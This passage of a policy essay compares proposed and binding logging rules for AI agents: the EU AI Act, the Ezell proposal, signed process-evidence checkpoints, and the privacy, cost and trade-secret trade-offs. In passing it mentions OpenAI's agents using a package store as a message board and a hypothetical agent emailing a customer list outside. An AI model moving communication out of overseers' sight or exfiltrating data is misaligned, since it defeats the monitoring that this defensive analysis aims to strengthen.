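| Ezell and colleagues | Full content of inputs, outputs and tool use | Reasoning text, and access to the model in severe cases | A default period, longer for riskier uses | Complete records by default | Developer and deployer; investigators on request |
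| Singapore Consensus | Agents' reasoning and rejected plans | Reasoning text | No binding period | No binding rule | Developers and deployers; no right to inspect |
| IETF draft | Seven fields, mostly metadata | Not among the seven | The operator's own policy | No explicit rule | Operator; no legal right to inspect |
| Audit-trails paper | Deployments, evaluations and approvals | Not its focus | No fixed period | No explicit rule | Operator's append-only store; auditors |

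The binding rules are the vaguest about what a log must contain, and the most detailed proposal has no legal force. None of them gives the customer who lost $180 a right to see the record. Under the Act, she would have to rely on an authority choosing to request it, which could happen only if the agent was high-risk.

### Which losses each rule would prevent

Suppose the EU extended the Act's logging articles unchanged to the refund agent, and the shop complied. The table shows which of the five ways of losing a record would still be possible under the Act, the EU code, and the proposal by Ezell and colleagues.

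| Cause of the loss | AI Act | EU code | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Truncation | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Early deletion | Prevented for six months | Prevented only after discovery | Depends on the default period |
| Logging off or missing | Partly prevented | Possible | Partly prevented |
| Model internals not kept | Possible | Possible | Prevented for reasoning text, partly for activations |

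The Act would help most against early deletion. A transcript the shop had recorded would still exist on day 45. Keeping logs for six months would also have covered most of the detection lags in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases.

The shop and a regulator would probably disagree about sampling. If the shop recorded one run in twenty and kept those records for six months, the regulator could object that the log can't be used to identify risky situations in the other nineteen. The shop could answer that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that a random sample is adequate for monitoring error rates. Both would have a point, because statistics are enough for some of the article's purposes, but not for those that need the record of a particular run.

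Truncation is a more serious weakness. An entry such as "payment tool called, success" might well pass as a relevant event, although it omits both the note and the destination account. Lawmakers can be more specific, as the EU was in its list for biometric systems. A similar list for agents could require the model version, the text the model received, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the permission that allowed the call. At the prices in the cost example, recording all of this would add very little to an operator's bill.

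The Act would make it harder for a provider to leave logging out of a system. It would do less about an agent that somebody forgot to connect to the logs. An authority that asks for logs receives whatever the operator has, and it can't confirm from logs the operator wrote itself that nothing is missing. The proposal by Ezell and colleagues has the same limitation. They also accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero-retention agreements, and suggest strict conditions for granting those agreements.

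*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a way to detect missing logs. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The harness saves a log of each session, and when the agents' work results in a code change, the software signs a statement linking the change to those logs. A checkpoint then blocks the release of any change whose statement is missing or invalid. An unlogged agent would soon attract attention because nobody could use its work.

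The log should contain the prompts, the reasoning and every tool call with its arguments and result, as far as the harness can record them. But few fields are mandatory, and the model's name is optional. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature can't prove that a signed statement is complete or true, or stop somebody from deleting it. They describe a design but report no results from using it.

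A checkpoint also works only for actions that pass through it. It could stop unlogged code from reaching customers, and a payment service could apply the same rule to refunds. Catching an agent that emailed a customer list to an outside address would require a checkpoint on the mail server too.

### The cost for small firms

Critics often object that logging rules burden small firms, which have no compliance department. Storage is a minor part of that burden, since keeping six months of the shop's transcripts costs about $23 a month. The paperwork will probably cost more. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention and records of human oversight among the gaps in deployers' evidence. An organisational chart isn't enough to show human oversight, so the firm needs a named reviewer, a rule for when that person intervenes, and a record of what happened when the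 system behaved abnormally.

The EU's amendment simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms but leaves the logging requirements unchanged. These firms can use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and most of them can run a simpler quality management system. Under the Act, a small firm that breaks the logging rules faces a fine of at most €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk up to €60,000.

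This seems a sensible way to divide the burden, since a small firm's agent can lose a customer's money as easily as a large firm's. Small shops that take card payments must already meet a stricter rule. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires them to keep twelve months of audit logs for the systems that handle card data.

*Right to History* argues that people should be entitled to a complete and verifiable record of whatever an agent does on their own hardware. The argument is persuasive for personal agents, because their owners bear the loss when something goes wrong. It is weaker for the shop, which pays for the record even though the customer has the strongest interest in it.

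### Privacy

Any rule that requires complete transcripts also requires operators to hold more personal data. Ezell and colleagues reply that operators can limit who sees the logs instead of what the logs record. Operators would publish only redacted logs, replace names with anonymous identifiers, and show investigators the full text when an incident justifies it. The AI Act similarly requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential.

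Neither answer helps if a thief steals the logs. But a legal minimum does help an operator comply with data protection law, because an operator required to keep customers' messages for six months can cite that duty to justify the period. Without such a duty, it has to justify the period itself. The shop would still have to do this because the Act doesn't cover the refund agent.

The Act is less clear about when logs must be deleted before six months. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Data protection law sets no fixed retention period, so one cautious lawyer could advise deleting a log after two months and another could advise keeping it for six. Official guidance on this point would help operators more than a longer minimum would.

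### Trade secrets

A complete log can reveal a company's system prompts, the design of its harness and the weaknesses of its safeguards. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep it from competitors, but they can also use that reason as an excuse to withhold it from critics.

The usual reply is to let only a few trusted people see the material. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators work at the developer's offices or through a restricted connection to the model. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents worked similarly. When the AI Office gives a company under investigation access to the Office's file, it has to respect business secrets, and it can set the terms of access if the parties disagree.

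Confidential access also has drawbacks. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse an incident in depth, and that outsiders can't check conclusions drawn from records they aren't allowed to see. They suggest publishing part of the incident data, or having investigators report regularly on trends. This would probably not satisfy Hugging Face, which wanted to see OpenAI's transcripts.
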